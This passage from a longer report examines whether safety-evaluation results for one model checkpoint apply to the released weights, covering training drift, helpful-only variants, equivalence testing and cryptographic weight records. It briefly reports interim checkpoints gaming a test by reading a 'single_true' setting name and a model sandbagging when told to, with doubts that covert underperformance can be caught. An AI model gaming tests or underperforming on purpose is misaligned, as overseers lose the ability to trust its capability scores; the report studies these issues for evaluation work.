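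The same extension had different effects on a smaller model. The AI laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think for 1,850 more steps with the original data and settings. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports a gain of 6.6 points in instruction following, as the larger model's results would suggest. But mathematics fell by 0.5 points, where the larger model had gained about 3, and chat fell by 10.5. The laboratory calls the result a drop-in upgrade, a description that fits instruction following better than chat.

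AIML-TUDA regards the model's loss of 1.6 points in coding as noise. By Ai2's figures for repeat tests, the loss is well outside the noise, because an average of three fairly stable coding tests varies little by chance. AIML-TUDA may have meant the variation between repeated training runs. Of Ai2's two mid-training runs, for example, one scored 1.4 points higher in mathematics and the other 0.9 points higher in coding.

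Repeat-test noise matters when judging whether two particular checkpoints differ, while variation between training runs matters when a developer argues from experience, for example that its final round of training "usually" adds two points. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that repeated runs differed more halfway through than at the end, especially for a 32-billion-weight model under strict scoring. If that holds more widely, an intermediate checkpoint is a less predictable guide to the final model than a late one, even apart from the effect of the remaining training.

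Some training runs fail. In *ThinkPrior* (2026), six runs used one method of choosing practice problems for 300 steps. Two finished below 5 percent on a standard mathematics test, two others fell 35 and 52 points from their peaks, and the remaining two had no such drop. A developer would notice a collapse that large and go back to an earlier checkpoint, so it is unlikely to reach users, but a smaller decline in a subject nobody was monitoring might.

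### What a few hours can do

Training stages can be much shorter than three weeks. The Apertus team's preference training of its 8-billion-weight model took under 12 hours. It produced the 13-point gain in tool use described above and raised the average over 37 benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 percent. The final stage took two hours and used safety-related prompts to train the model to follow a charter of values that the developers had written. Charter scores rose by 9.9 points.

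The team kept that final stage short and gentle to preserve earlier gains, and on most tests the gains held. But tool use fell from 52.9 to 48.2 percent, and GPQA, which the team had kept out of development, fell from 31.2 to 26.8 percent. GPQA scores are noisy, so that fall may be partly chance. Still, a tester who measured tool use just before this stage would have overstated the final model's score by almost five points.

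The larger Apertus model changed less evenly during its preference training. It gained 13.9 points on a planning test and 12.5 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but lost 8.5 on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Its overall average rose by 5.9 points. Gains and losses offset each other in such an average, so it is poor evidence that a model has changed only slightly or improved across the board.

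A mistake can also look like an effect of training. When the team first tried the charter stage on the larger model, the model's mathematics scores fell, and the team released it without that stage. The team later traced the problem to two runs that had used different settings for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With matching settings, most capabilities hardly changed. If the team had released the faulty checkpoint, its real abilities would have been better than its scores, and a later fix could have restored the scores without anyone intending to make the model more capable.

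### When more than the weights changes

The best-known public comparison of a preview and a release concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7 percent within the public leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The released o3, which the foundation tested in April 2025, scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium.

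The released o3 scored a third lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the preview had four months earlier, but the two differed in several ways, so the drop does not show that further training reduced o3's ability by that much. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 was a different model, it accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products. Users could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. The preview's training had also included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI had not trained the released model on it directly.

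Differences in computing power explain part of the gap. More computing power added 12 points to the preview's score, and moving from low to medium effort added 12 to the released model's. Missing answers explain little. At medium effort, the released model returned 93 of 100 answers and the foundation marked the other seven wrong, but even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60 percent. At high effort, it returned 37 answers and got 82 percent of them right, but the foundation warned against using that figure because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

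That leaves at least 16 points between the preview's lower score and the best reliable score one could credit to the release. The change in weights, the remaining difference in computing and the preview's training on similar puzzles all contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each did. To measure that, a tester would need to run both sets of weights with the same amount of computing, on puzzles that neither was trained on.

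The effect of settings is easier to isolate in Apertus, because users can switch its reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, switching reasoning on raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from 51.2 to 71.4 percent. All the post-training after the first stage of worked examples had raised its score with reasoning off by only 7 points. Someone who compared an early checkpoint with reasoning on to the final one with reasoning off would conclude that the model had got worse.

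How a score changes between checkpoints can depend on the test settings. Between the first and last post-training stages, the same model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, stayed at about 85 percent with reasoning off but fell from 51.4 to 26.2 percent with it on. The model probably did not lose programming skill, since its score on a similar test with reasoning on rose slightly. It may have run out of space more often, or written more answers in a form that the grader missed. Xu and colleagues also report two HumanEval scores for the released model with reasoning off, 68.8 percent in one table and 85.5 in another. The weights were the same, so the gap of almost 17 points presumably came from other differences in the test settings.

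Style was the largest factor in the ranking gap between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the released weights ranked 32nd when LMArena added them. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first entry was a customised model.

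Voters on such a site respond to length, warmth and formatting as well as correctness, so the drop of 30 places is weak evidence about what either version could do. Automated judges of chat respond to similar features, which helps explain why chat scores were among the least stable in the open models. Two hours of charter training raised the smaller Apertus model's AlpacaEval score by 10 points, while longer reinforcement learning lowered the Olmo models' scores by 5 to 10 points. Dangerous-capability evaluations seldom depend on votes, but some rely on experts to rate a model's plans or advice, and style could affect those ratings too.

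### GPT-6 Astra and its helpful-only version

OpenAI's card for Astra reports dangerous-capability scores for two versions of the model, Astra itself and a helpful-only version, which is rare for a frontier model. The scores come from three tests that bear on whether a model could help an expert design a new biological threat, which is OpenAI's Critical level. Each version had to predict how small changes to the human protein SHP2 affect its function, which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, and which mutations appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves.

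| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | – | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version scored higher than Astra on two tests and lower on one. If refusals had lowered Astra's scores, Astra should have scored lower on all three, so the differences probably have another cause, which could be the rest of the training or chance.

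OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores in its discussion of the tests, and the tests are small. The coronavirus data cover three viruses and 35 mammalian receptors, or at most 105 combinations, and OpenAI scored only the ones it had held back. If the score behaved like an ordinary correlation, each result would have a standard error of about 0.08 even with all 105 combinations, which is more than twice the 0.03 gap between the versions. The estimate of the gap is somewhat more precise than that because both versions answered the same questions, but without repeat runs there is no good reason to think the gap is real. The SHP2 gap of 0.05 is a little more credible because it is based on about 200 held-back mutations measured under three conditions.

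The difference between the two versions of Astra hardly matters for OpenAI's purpose, because both are far from all three thresholds and the gaps between them are at most a quarter of the remaining distance. It matters more for judging progress, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores between the two versions on the coronavirus test. Whether Astra is better than the older model on that test depends on which version is compared.

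Refusals make a larger difference on OpenAI's tests for the lower level of biological risk, called High. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra scored 55.8 percent unadjusted and 63.1 percent with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio itself tested a pre-release checkpoint on what appears to be the same test, excluded refused questions, and got 57.8 percent. The scoring rule can account for differences of this size, so the three scores are almost no evidence of whether the checkpoints differed.

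Another score from Astra's development was misleading because some interim checkpoints found a shortcut. In an older test, now retired, the model had to pick out the one protein in each group of five that binds to its target, without being told that there was only one. These checkpoints inferred that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". A checkpoint can therefore outscore its successor by finding a shortcut, and people can detect this only by reading the transcripts.

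### Different checkpoints, different strengths

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it generally ran every dangerous-capability evaluation on every checkpoint it examined, including several with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final candidates. It found that some checkpoints did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, and that later checkpoints were not better at everything.

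This fits the results from open models. Ai2's two mid-training runs had the same split on a small scale, and logic improved during the longer Olmo run while chat got worse. Two checkpoints that perform equally well at coding may therefore still differ in virology.

Anthropic responded by compiling the highest score that any checkpoint achieved on each test in the report that its decision-makers used. This is cautious, and the resulting profile may describe a model more capable than any actual checkpoint. It also favours lucky runs, since the highest of six noisy scores will usually be above the typical one. That error is tolerable when ruling out a dangerous capability, but it makes comparison with the next model harder, especially if Anthropic tests a different number of checkpoints.

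### What a gap of days or months implies

The time between two checkpoints is a poor guide to how much capability has changed. The final two hours of Apertus training changed some scores by 5 to 10 points, while three weeks of extra reinforcement learning left Olmo's coding performance unchanged. The K2 flagship's large late gain on Terminal-Bench took only days of training. The amount of training done in a day also varies between companies. Ai2 ran about 74 steps a day on 224 GPUs, and a large company could run far more.

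The type of training done after the test is a better guide to how much capability changed than the time elapsed. A few days of training on tone or refusals may leave hacking skill unchanged, though refusals can still lower the score, while a few days of training on software agent tasks could change that skill a great deal. After several months, the developer may have replaced the model altogether, as OpenAI did with o3, and the earlier result is then closer to a result for a predecessor.

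How much a score changes also depends on the type of test. Xu and colleagues included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, at every stage. The smaller Apertus model scored between 50.7 and 53.4 percent and the larger between 54.6 and 56.9, while the smaller model's tool-use score varied by more than 20 points. Most of a model's knowledge comes from earlier training on large amounts of text, so it makes sense that post-training would change its recall less than its ability to act. This suggests that an early result on a knowledge test is more likely to hold for the released model than an early result on a test of whether an agent can break into a network. The evidence is limited, however, because it covers only two models and WMDP is an easy kind of test by current standards.

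Very little public data shows how scores on the harder tests that now drive release decisions change between checkpoints. Astra's three pairs of scores compare a release with a variant, so they don't show how ability changed over time. SecureBio had both a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one, but OpenAI's summary gives its knowledge scores for the first and its score for evading DNA-order screening for the second, so the two can't be compared on the same test. Anthropic's practice with Claude Opus 4 must have produced the right kind of data, since it involved repeating the same biological, cyber and autonomy tests on successive checkpoints, but the scores in its card come from the final model unless it specifies otherwise. Publishing the earlier checkpoints' scores, even as a range for each test, would give outsiders their first real estimate of how much a dangerous capability changes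 in the last weeks of training.

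## When test results for one version can stand for another

A developer that tests one version of a model and releases another usually explains why the test results still apply. Four reasons recur in system cards.

### The same base model with a little more training

OpenAI gave this reason for o1. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that dangerous ability comes mostly from pretraining, which both versions share. The second is that the training after the test neither taught the model anything relevant nor uncovered an ability the testers had missed. Scores from open models suggest that the first assumption is more likely to hold for recalling facts than for working as an agent. Whether the second holds depends on what the later training contained, and a developer could support it by listing the data and tasks it used after saving the tested checkpoint.

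OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that US and British government testers had a "representative launch checkpoint". Calling the checkpoint representative amounts to claiming that its capabilities were equivalent to those of the released model, and that claim needs a comparison to support it. SecureBio took a sounder approach. It tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in the first half of April 2026, noted that they differed slightly from the deployed model, and planned to rerun its tests on that model.

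### The same weights with more computing

OpenAI sells a "Pro" setting of its main models that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat most of its safety tests. The two have the same weights, so there is no later training to account for, but the extra computing must not move any relevant score across a threshold. OpenAI did test Pro directly on biology, because parallel computing can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. Using a proxy only where there is room for error is sensible.

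The GPT-5.5 card gives an idea of how much margin to allow when GPT-5.5's results stand in for Pro's. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26, so Pro's gain over the older model was about six times GPT-5.5's. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a 30 percent jump would call for investigation. It measured the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of about 8 points was far below the threshold, but the relative gain was 27 percent. On the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80 percent expert baseline and Pro scored 81.67 percent, which on 60 questions is one more right answer than the baseline. This changed nothing because OpenAI already treated the model as High.

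Outsiders have objected to the practice. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) is a post that Parv Mahajan and a co-author wrote after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, and they could find no official safety results to compare with theirs. They later added a correction saying that Pro was probably the same model with extra software around it and that OpenAI had explained its policy before. They still held that safety tests should cover the best system a customer can use.

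A commenter on the post suggested a better defence of OpenAI's position. If the company has shown that the underlying model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, its own software adds no new danger. For this to hold, the tests of the underlying model would have to include software at least as good as Pro's.

### A stronger model as a ceiling

When a developer has tested a strong model thoroughly and found it below a threshold, it may argue that a weaker model must be below the threshold too. This saves a lot of work, but the argument holds only if the second model is weaker at the abilities that matter for the threat, not just on average.

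Anthropic relied on this argument for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It judged the model weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had gone through the full set of biological tests, including trials with people, and had fallen short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
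| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Long virology task 1, end to end | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2, end to end | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Pathogens that evaded DNA-order screening | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RNA design, best sequence | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top 5 percent of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Virus-shell prediction, no data or tools | 0.798 | 0.837 |

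Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of these measures, and Anthropic gave reasons for discounting both. On DNA screening, it believes the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, nobody knows what Mythos Preview should have scored, so the test can't set an upper limit on Opus 4.8's ability.

On RNA prediction, Anthropic pointed out that a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences, and that Opus 4.8 ranked those badly. This is a good argument about practical use, but Anthropic added the top-5-percent measure after finding that it separated recent models better, and each model made only eight attempts. The result would have been more convincing if Anthropic had chosen the measure in advance.

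An overall ranking is an average, so it can only put an upper limit on abilities that rise and fall with that average. It is reasonable evidence about a long project that draws on many skills, because a model that is worse at most steps will probably be worse at the whole project. But a lower-ranked model can still be better at a particular skill, as the RNA prediction scores illustrate. The CB-2 threshold concerns a whole project, which helps Anthropic's case. Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold because of weak open-ended reasoning, poor strategic judgement and trouble picking out the best hypotheses, so Opus 4.8 would have to be better at those things to cross it. That seems unlikely for a model that also did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests, but none of the automated tests measures judgement directly.

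Anthropic had better evidence on whether Opus 4.8 could automate AI research. It again argued from the ranking, but it also collected failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions with the final model, such as inventing facts and repeating mistakes after being corrected. It had less evidence on chemistry because it ran no dedicated chemical-weapons exercise and instead inferred an upper limit on the model's ability from the biology tests and one organic chemistry test.

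OpenAI applied a stricter version of the argument to GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model. OpenAI skipped the biological tests for the Critical level because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Requiring a lower score on every test is much safer than comparing averages, but it still assumes that models rank in the same order on biological design as on laboratory troubleshooting. Models don't always keep the same order across tests: GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely deployed model at the time, was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting virus evolution (12.58 against 11.35, where lower is better).

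Smaller models can also outperform larger ones. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks for GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini broke into one network in 2 of 30 unaided attempts, while the full model never broke into any. With hints, mini was the first model to complete a harder scenario. OpenAI thought mini probably did better because the full model's attempts were typically shorter. A developer that tested only the full model and treated its results as an upper limit for smaller models would have underestimated mini.

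### A helpful-only version as a ceiling

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that using a helpful-only version rests on the premise that a model without safety measures should be at least about as capable as the safeguarded one on tasks that neither refuses. They add that developers may have to make such a version specially, and that the extra training can affect other abilities.

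SecureBio's results for GPT-5 suggest that this happens. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, a version of GPT-5 Thinking dated July 13 scored 53.7 percent and a helpful-only version dated July 26 scored 42.9 percent. Each figure is an average of ten runs, which varied by about 3 points, so random variation between runs cannot explain the gap. The helpful-only version also did worse on both forms of SecureBio's virology test and about the same on two other tests. OpenAI's earlier o3 had a similar gap on the pathogen test, with 58.3 percent for the standard version and 46.0 percent for the helpful-only one. The helpful-only training may have removed some knowledge or made the models worse at the answer format. Whatever the cause, the helpful-only scores are not an upper limit on what the released models knew.

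Helpful-only versions are still necessary. On SecureBio's agent and long-form tasks, the safeguarded GPT-5 Thinking refused every prompt, so only the helpful-only version's results were informative. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing both versions and reporting both sets of results. A developer can then use the higher score on each test, as OpenAI did for Astra's Critical-level biology tests.

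### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

All four arguments are ways to avoid comparing the two versions directly. A developer that does compare them may still misread the result. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI concludes that the model performs "on par" with its predecessor at avoiding disallowed content, and adds that most of the declines "are not statistically significant". A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a small test can miss a large difference.

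Suppose two versions of a model each answer 322 questions, the number in SecureBio's virology test as OpenAI ran it on Astra, and each gets about half right. If the second version is really 6 percentage points better, an ordinary significance test on the two totals will miss the improvement about two times in three. Using fewer questions makes a miss more likely, which gives a developer who wants to find no difference an incentive to run a shorter test.

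Equivalence testing assumes that two versions differ until the data show otherwise. The tester first declares a margin, *m*, the largest difference that would not matter. Using a procedure known as two one-sided tests, the tester then tries to reject both the claim that the second version is better by *m* or more and the claim that it is worse by *m* or more. If the data reject both at the 5 percent level, the versions are equivalent within that margin. An easier way to get the same result is to calculate the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −*m* and +*m*.

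A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how 12 models did on logic puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference on matched puzzles, but no such difference exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

The margin has to suit the purpose of the comparison. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models because the next group was at least 30 points away. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin by doubling a tolerance taken from its own measurements. Neither margin would suit a decision about biological weapons, where the distance to the danger threshold matters.

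### How many questions it takes

If two versions each score 50 percent on a 322-question test, the results still cannot establish that their accuracies are within 5 points of each other. For two independent runs of *n* questions with accuracy *p*, the standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.9 points in this case. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or about ±6.5 points.

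To have an 80 percent chance of establishing it when the versions really are equal, the tester needs

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*².

The 1.282 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of failing on each side. With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, each version needs about 1,700 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

Pairing the results by question considerably reduces the standard error of the difference between the two versions' scores. If both versions answer the same *n* questions, the many that both get right or both get wrong contribute no difference. Only the share on which they disagree, *d*, adds noise, so the standard error becomes roughly √(*d*/*n*).

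| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | 90% interval with 322 questions | Questions needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (answers unrelated) | ±6.5 points | about 1,710 |
| 25% | ±4.6 points | about 860 |
| 12% | ±3.2 points | about 410 |
| 5% | ±2.0 points | about 170 |

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured this disagreement in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median was 12 percent. At that level, pairing cuts the number of questions needed to about a quarter. Further training may well cause more disagreement than compression does, so a developer should measure the disagreement between its own two versions before relying on that reduction.

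Singh's tables of required sample sizes use 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28. With 0.84, each of the two tests has an 80 percent chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only about 60 percent. The sample sizes should be nearly 40 percent larger to give the stated 80 percent chance of passing both.

A safety decision often needs only one of the two tests, because the danger is that the release is more capable than the tested version. In that case, 0.84 is the right figure. With 12 percent disagreement, about 300 questions can rule out a gain of 5 points, so SecureBio's 322 would be enough. Both tests are needed when the old score will also be a baseline for the next model.

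Pairing requires the answers to individual questions, which outsiders rarely have. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a margin in advance or came with question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim. Question-by-question results are also needed to detect changes that don't affect the total score. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A model's total score on a virology test could likewise stay the same while the model improved on the few most dangerous questions.

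The test software has to be identical too. In Singh's study, changing only the rule for extracting answers from the same model output raised one accuracy score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

### A short retest on the release weights

These methods suggest a compromise between repeating all the tests and repeating none. While the slow tests run on an earlier checkpoint, the developer also runs a short, fixed set of automated tests on it and keeps every answer. After choosing the release weights, the developer runs the same set on them with the same prompts, tools and grading, and compares the two sets of answers question by question.

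When a developer reruns a set of quick tests on a new version, the new scores replace the old ones. Comparing the old and new scores also helps the developer judge whether results from tests it cannot repeat quickly, such as trials with people, still apply. The set should therefore include tests close to the slow ones in subject and skill, such as laboratory troubleshooting for a biology trial and short intrusion tasks for a long network attack. If scores on these have barely changed, the slow results probably still apply. This assumes that performance on the quick and slow tests changes together, which a developer could check on past models for which it has both kinds of result.

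The developer sets the margin for each test before the rerun, based on the distance between the earlier score and the danger threshold. This distance varies widely in OpenAI's figures. Astra was 0.30 short of the provisional threshold on the coronavirus test, so even a large gain would leave it below the threshold. On predicting virus shells, it was only 0.07 short (0.528 against 0.600). GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2 percent on unwritten laboratory knowledge, where the threshold is 80, so no test of practical length could prove that a later version stayed below it. The margin should be smaller than the full distance, perhaps half of it, because the earlier score is uncertain.

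If the upper end of the interval is below the margin on every test, the earlier results still apply. If the gain exceeds the margin on any test, the developer repeats the full evaluation in that domain. If the interval includes the margin, the developer should test with more questions or, if there are none, treat the margin as exceeded.

Using several tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If five independent tests each have an 80 percent chance of clearing an unchanged model, all five will clear it only about a third of the time. Raising each test's chance to 95 percent takes about 520 questions per test at 12 percent disagreement, and all five will then clear it about three-quarters of the time.

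The design is weakest on agent tasks. With 40 tasks, one attempt at each and 25 percent disagreement, the interval is about ±13 points, and late training changes this kind of ability most. Running each task many times and comparing success rates helps, but 40 tasks are still a small sample of what an attacker might try.

The design also depends on the model trying its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Developers have to keep the questions out of training, since a fixed set loses its value once a model has learned the answers.

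Testing the final weights with automated question sets should add little delay to a release. These tests need no recruits or expert graders, and they can run while the company copies the weights to its servers and prepares its safeguards. The computing is also affordable. Mahajan accidentally spent $6,000 on a benchmark run, but that was on one of the most expensive settings on the market. Developers can still object that a failed retest could delay a release by weeks. Mahajan and the co-author propose that one to three people at an outside organisation run a standard set on every major model released without a substantial system card. An outside run after release would be a useful check, but a developer's own run before release could still change the decision to release the model.

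The second part is more serious, because a developer facing a delay of weeks has a reason to choose a generous margin. Publishing the margin before the rerun would make that harder. A developer that cannot wait can instead assume that the release has crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

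## Records that identify the tested weights

A retest on the release weights compares two versions of a model, so the developer has to know exactly which ones they are. A digest, a short value computed from the file itself, identifies each version without the ambiguity that step numbers and codenames can have.

### How a digest identifies a checkpoint

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing a single bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. Nobody can work back from the digest to the weights either, so a developer could print the digest of a secret model in its system card. An auditor who later got access to the file could recompute the digest and compare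 the two. A small drawback is that if the weights leaked, anyone could use the digest to confirm that the leak was genuine.

Hashing a large model is slow but practical. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. At that rate the K2 flagship would take about half an hour, or less if several processors shared the work. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that computes the digest on the GPU while the checkpoint is still in GPU memory, before anyone has copied the file.

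A large model is spread over many files, so the developer needs a manifest, which lists each file with its digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends putting the manifest into a standard form and hashing it. The resulting root digest identifies the whole collection, and someone who holds only a few of the files can still check them against the manifest.

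Besides the weights, the manifest should include the configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. It should also include the tokenizer, which can change without anyone retraining the model. The Indian company Gnani.AI added 32,000 entries to the vocabulary of an NVIDIA model, and Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report that one of those entries was later given a new label and purpose. A digest of the tokenizer file would reveal that the file had changed, and a note in the manifest could explain how.

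It is easy to miss adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that software adds to the main ones when it loads a model. If a developer made a helpful-only version by training an adapter and leaving the main files unchanged, those files would have the same digests in both versions. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an adapter needs its own digest and a cryptographic link to the model it modifies.

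### Why the same weights can give different digests

Matching digests are very strong evidence that two files are identical, but a mismatch is much less informative because files can differ even when the weights are the same. For example, splitting a model into 40 files instead of 20 changes every file's digest without changing any weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that a popular tool for compressing models can write the location of one of its input files into the output. Two people who perform the same conversion in different folders then get different digests for the whole file.

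A fixed file layout prevents most of this. A developer can also compute a digest for each tensor, a named block of weights such as one matrix in one layer. The digest should cover the tensor's name, shape, number format and values. Sorting the digests by tensor name and hashing the list gives a root digest that doesn't depend on how the weights are split across files.

Tensor digests can't link two versions of a model stored in different number formats, because converting the weights changes the stored values. Gnani.AI's planned 8-bit version takes up 32 gigabytes instead of 63.5. Raj and colleagues found an average difference of 0.06 percentage points between the two on 32 benchmarks, but every converted tensor would have a different digest. To link the two versions, an auditor has to repeat the conversion and check that the output matches the 8-bit version.

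Repeating a conversion on a different type of processor can change the output. Liu and Tsai compressed one model into four formats on two types of processor. Each machine produced the same output every time, but the outputs differed between the two machines for three of the four formats. The cause was a compiler setting that lets a processor multiply and add in one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. With that setting off, all four outputs matched, and the one compressed model they tested for quality was not measurably worse.

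Few publishers record such details. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found none that fully recorded how the publisher had built the conversion software. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They could reproduce only one from the published descriptions. After adding the compiler setting and the exact format of each tensor, they could reproduce seven.

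Some conversions also use a calibration file, which contains statistics from running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text with the same software release, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The differences were typically a few thousandths of a percent, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The developer therefore has to keep the original file.

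A signed conversion record should contain the digests of the source, the output and the calibration file, along with the tool's version, its build settings and the format of each tensor. An auditor who skips this record and accepts any copy whose weights are very close to the original could miss tampering. When Liu and Tsai tested this approach, their statistics could distinguish rounding differences from randomly placed tampering once the tampering affected more than about 0.2 percent of the weights, but did not detect a targeted edit.

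### OpenSSF Model Signing

A digest does not show who recorded it, so the developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this, published by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights. It lists every file in the model with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list. The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity.

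NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs its Granite language models, using a certificate for versions 5.0 and later and Sigstore for earlier ones, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for automatic signing on Kaggle, the company's site for sharing models and datasets.

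In all three cases, people can download the weights and hash them. A customer of a closed model has access only to an endpoint, so they cannot hash the weights. The same format would still be useful between a developer and an auditor. The developer could sign a manifest for every checkpoint it tests and deposit the root digest in a public log. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication.

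CoSAI also suggests signing statements about a model, including its score on a test. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. This makes it hard for the developer to deny the statement or quietly revise it later, though the statement could still be false.

### Lineage records

If the tested version and the release weights have different digests, a lineage record can show an auditor what happened in between. It has one entry for each change to the weights, with the digest of the starting checkpoint, the type of training, the data and code, the number of training steps, and the digest of the result. A merge has several starting checkpoints, as when the K2 Team combined its five experts. If each entry also includes the digest of the entry before it, changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the digest in the next one.

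Raj and colleagues published a good example of what such a record should contain, though without the cryptography. Their table traces the Gnani.AI model from NVIDIA's base checkpoint through ten stages: an expanded tokenizer, a warm-up for the new vocabulary, three phases of further pretraining, four of training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning. It shows that the last worked-example phase started from iteration 2,000 of the one before. It also separates experimental branches from the release's ancestors, which is useful because a helpful-only version is usually a branch too. The table identifies most stages by name, so an auditor with the files would have to trust their labels unless each row also included a digest.

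In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output. Sharif notes that two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can list a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

The description of the training data is the most useful part for deciding whether an old test result still applies. For o1, such a description would have let an outside expert judge whether any tasks used in training between the two checkpoints were relevant to biology or hacking.

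### A minimum record for one evaluation

Existing tools collect much of what an auditor would need. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log for every task it runs, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for results from many such tools, with fields for who ran the test, the settings and, optionally, the full transcripts. But the format identifies a model by its developer and name, not by a digest.

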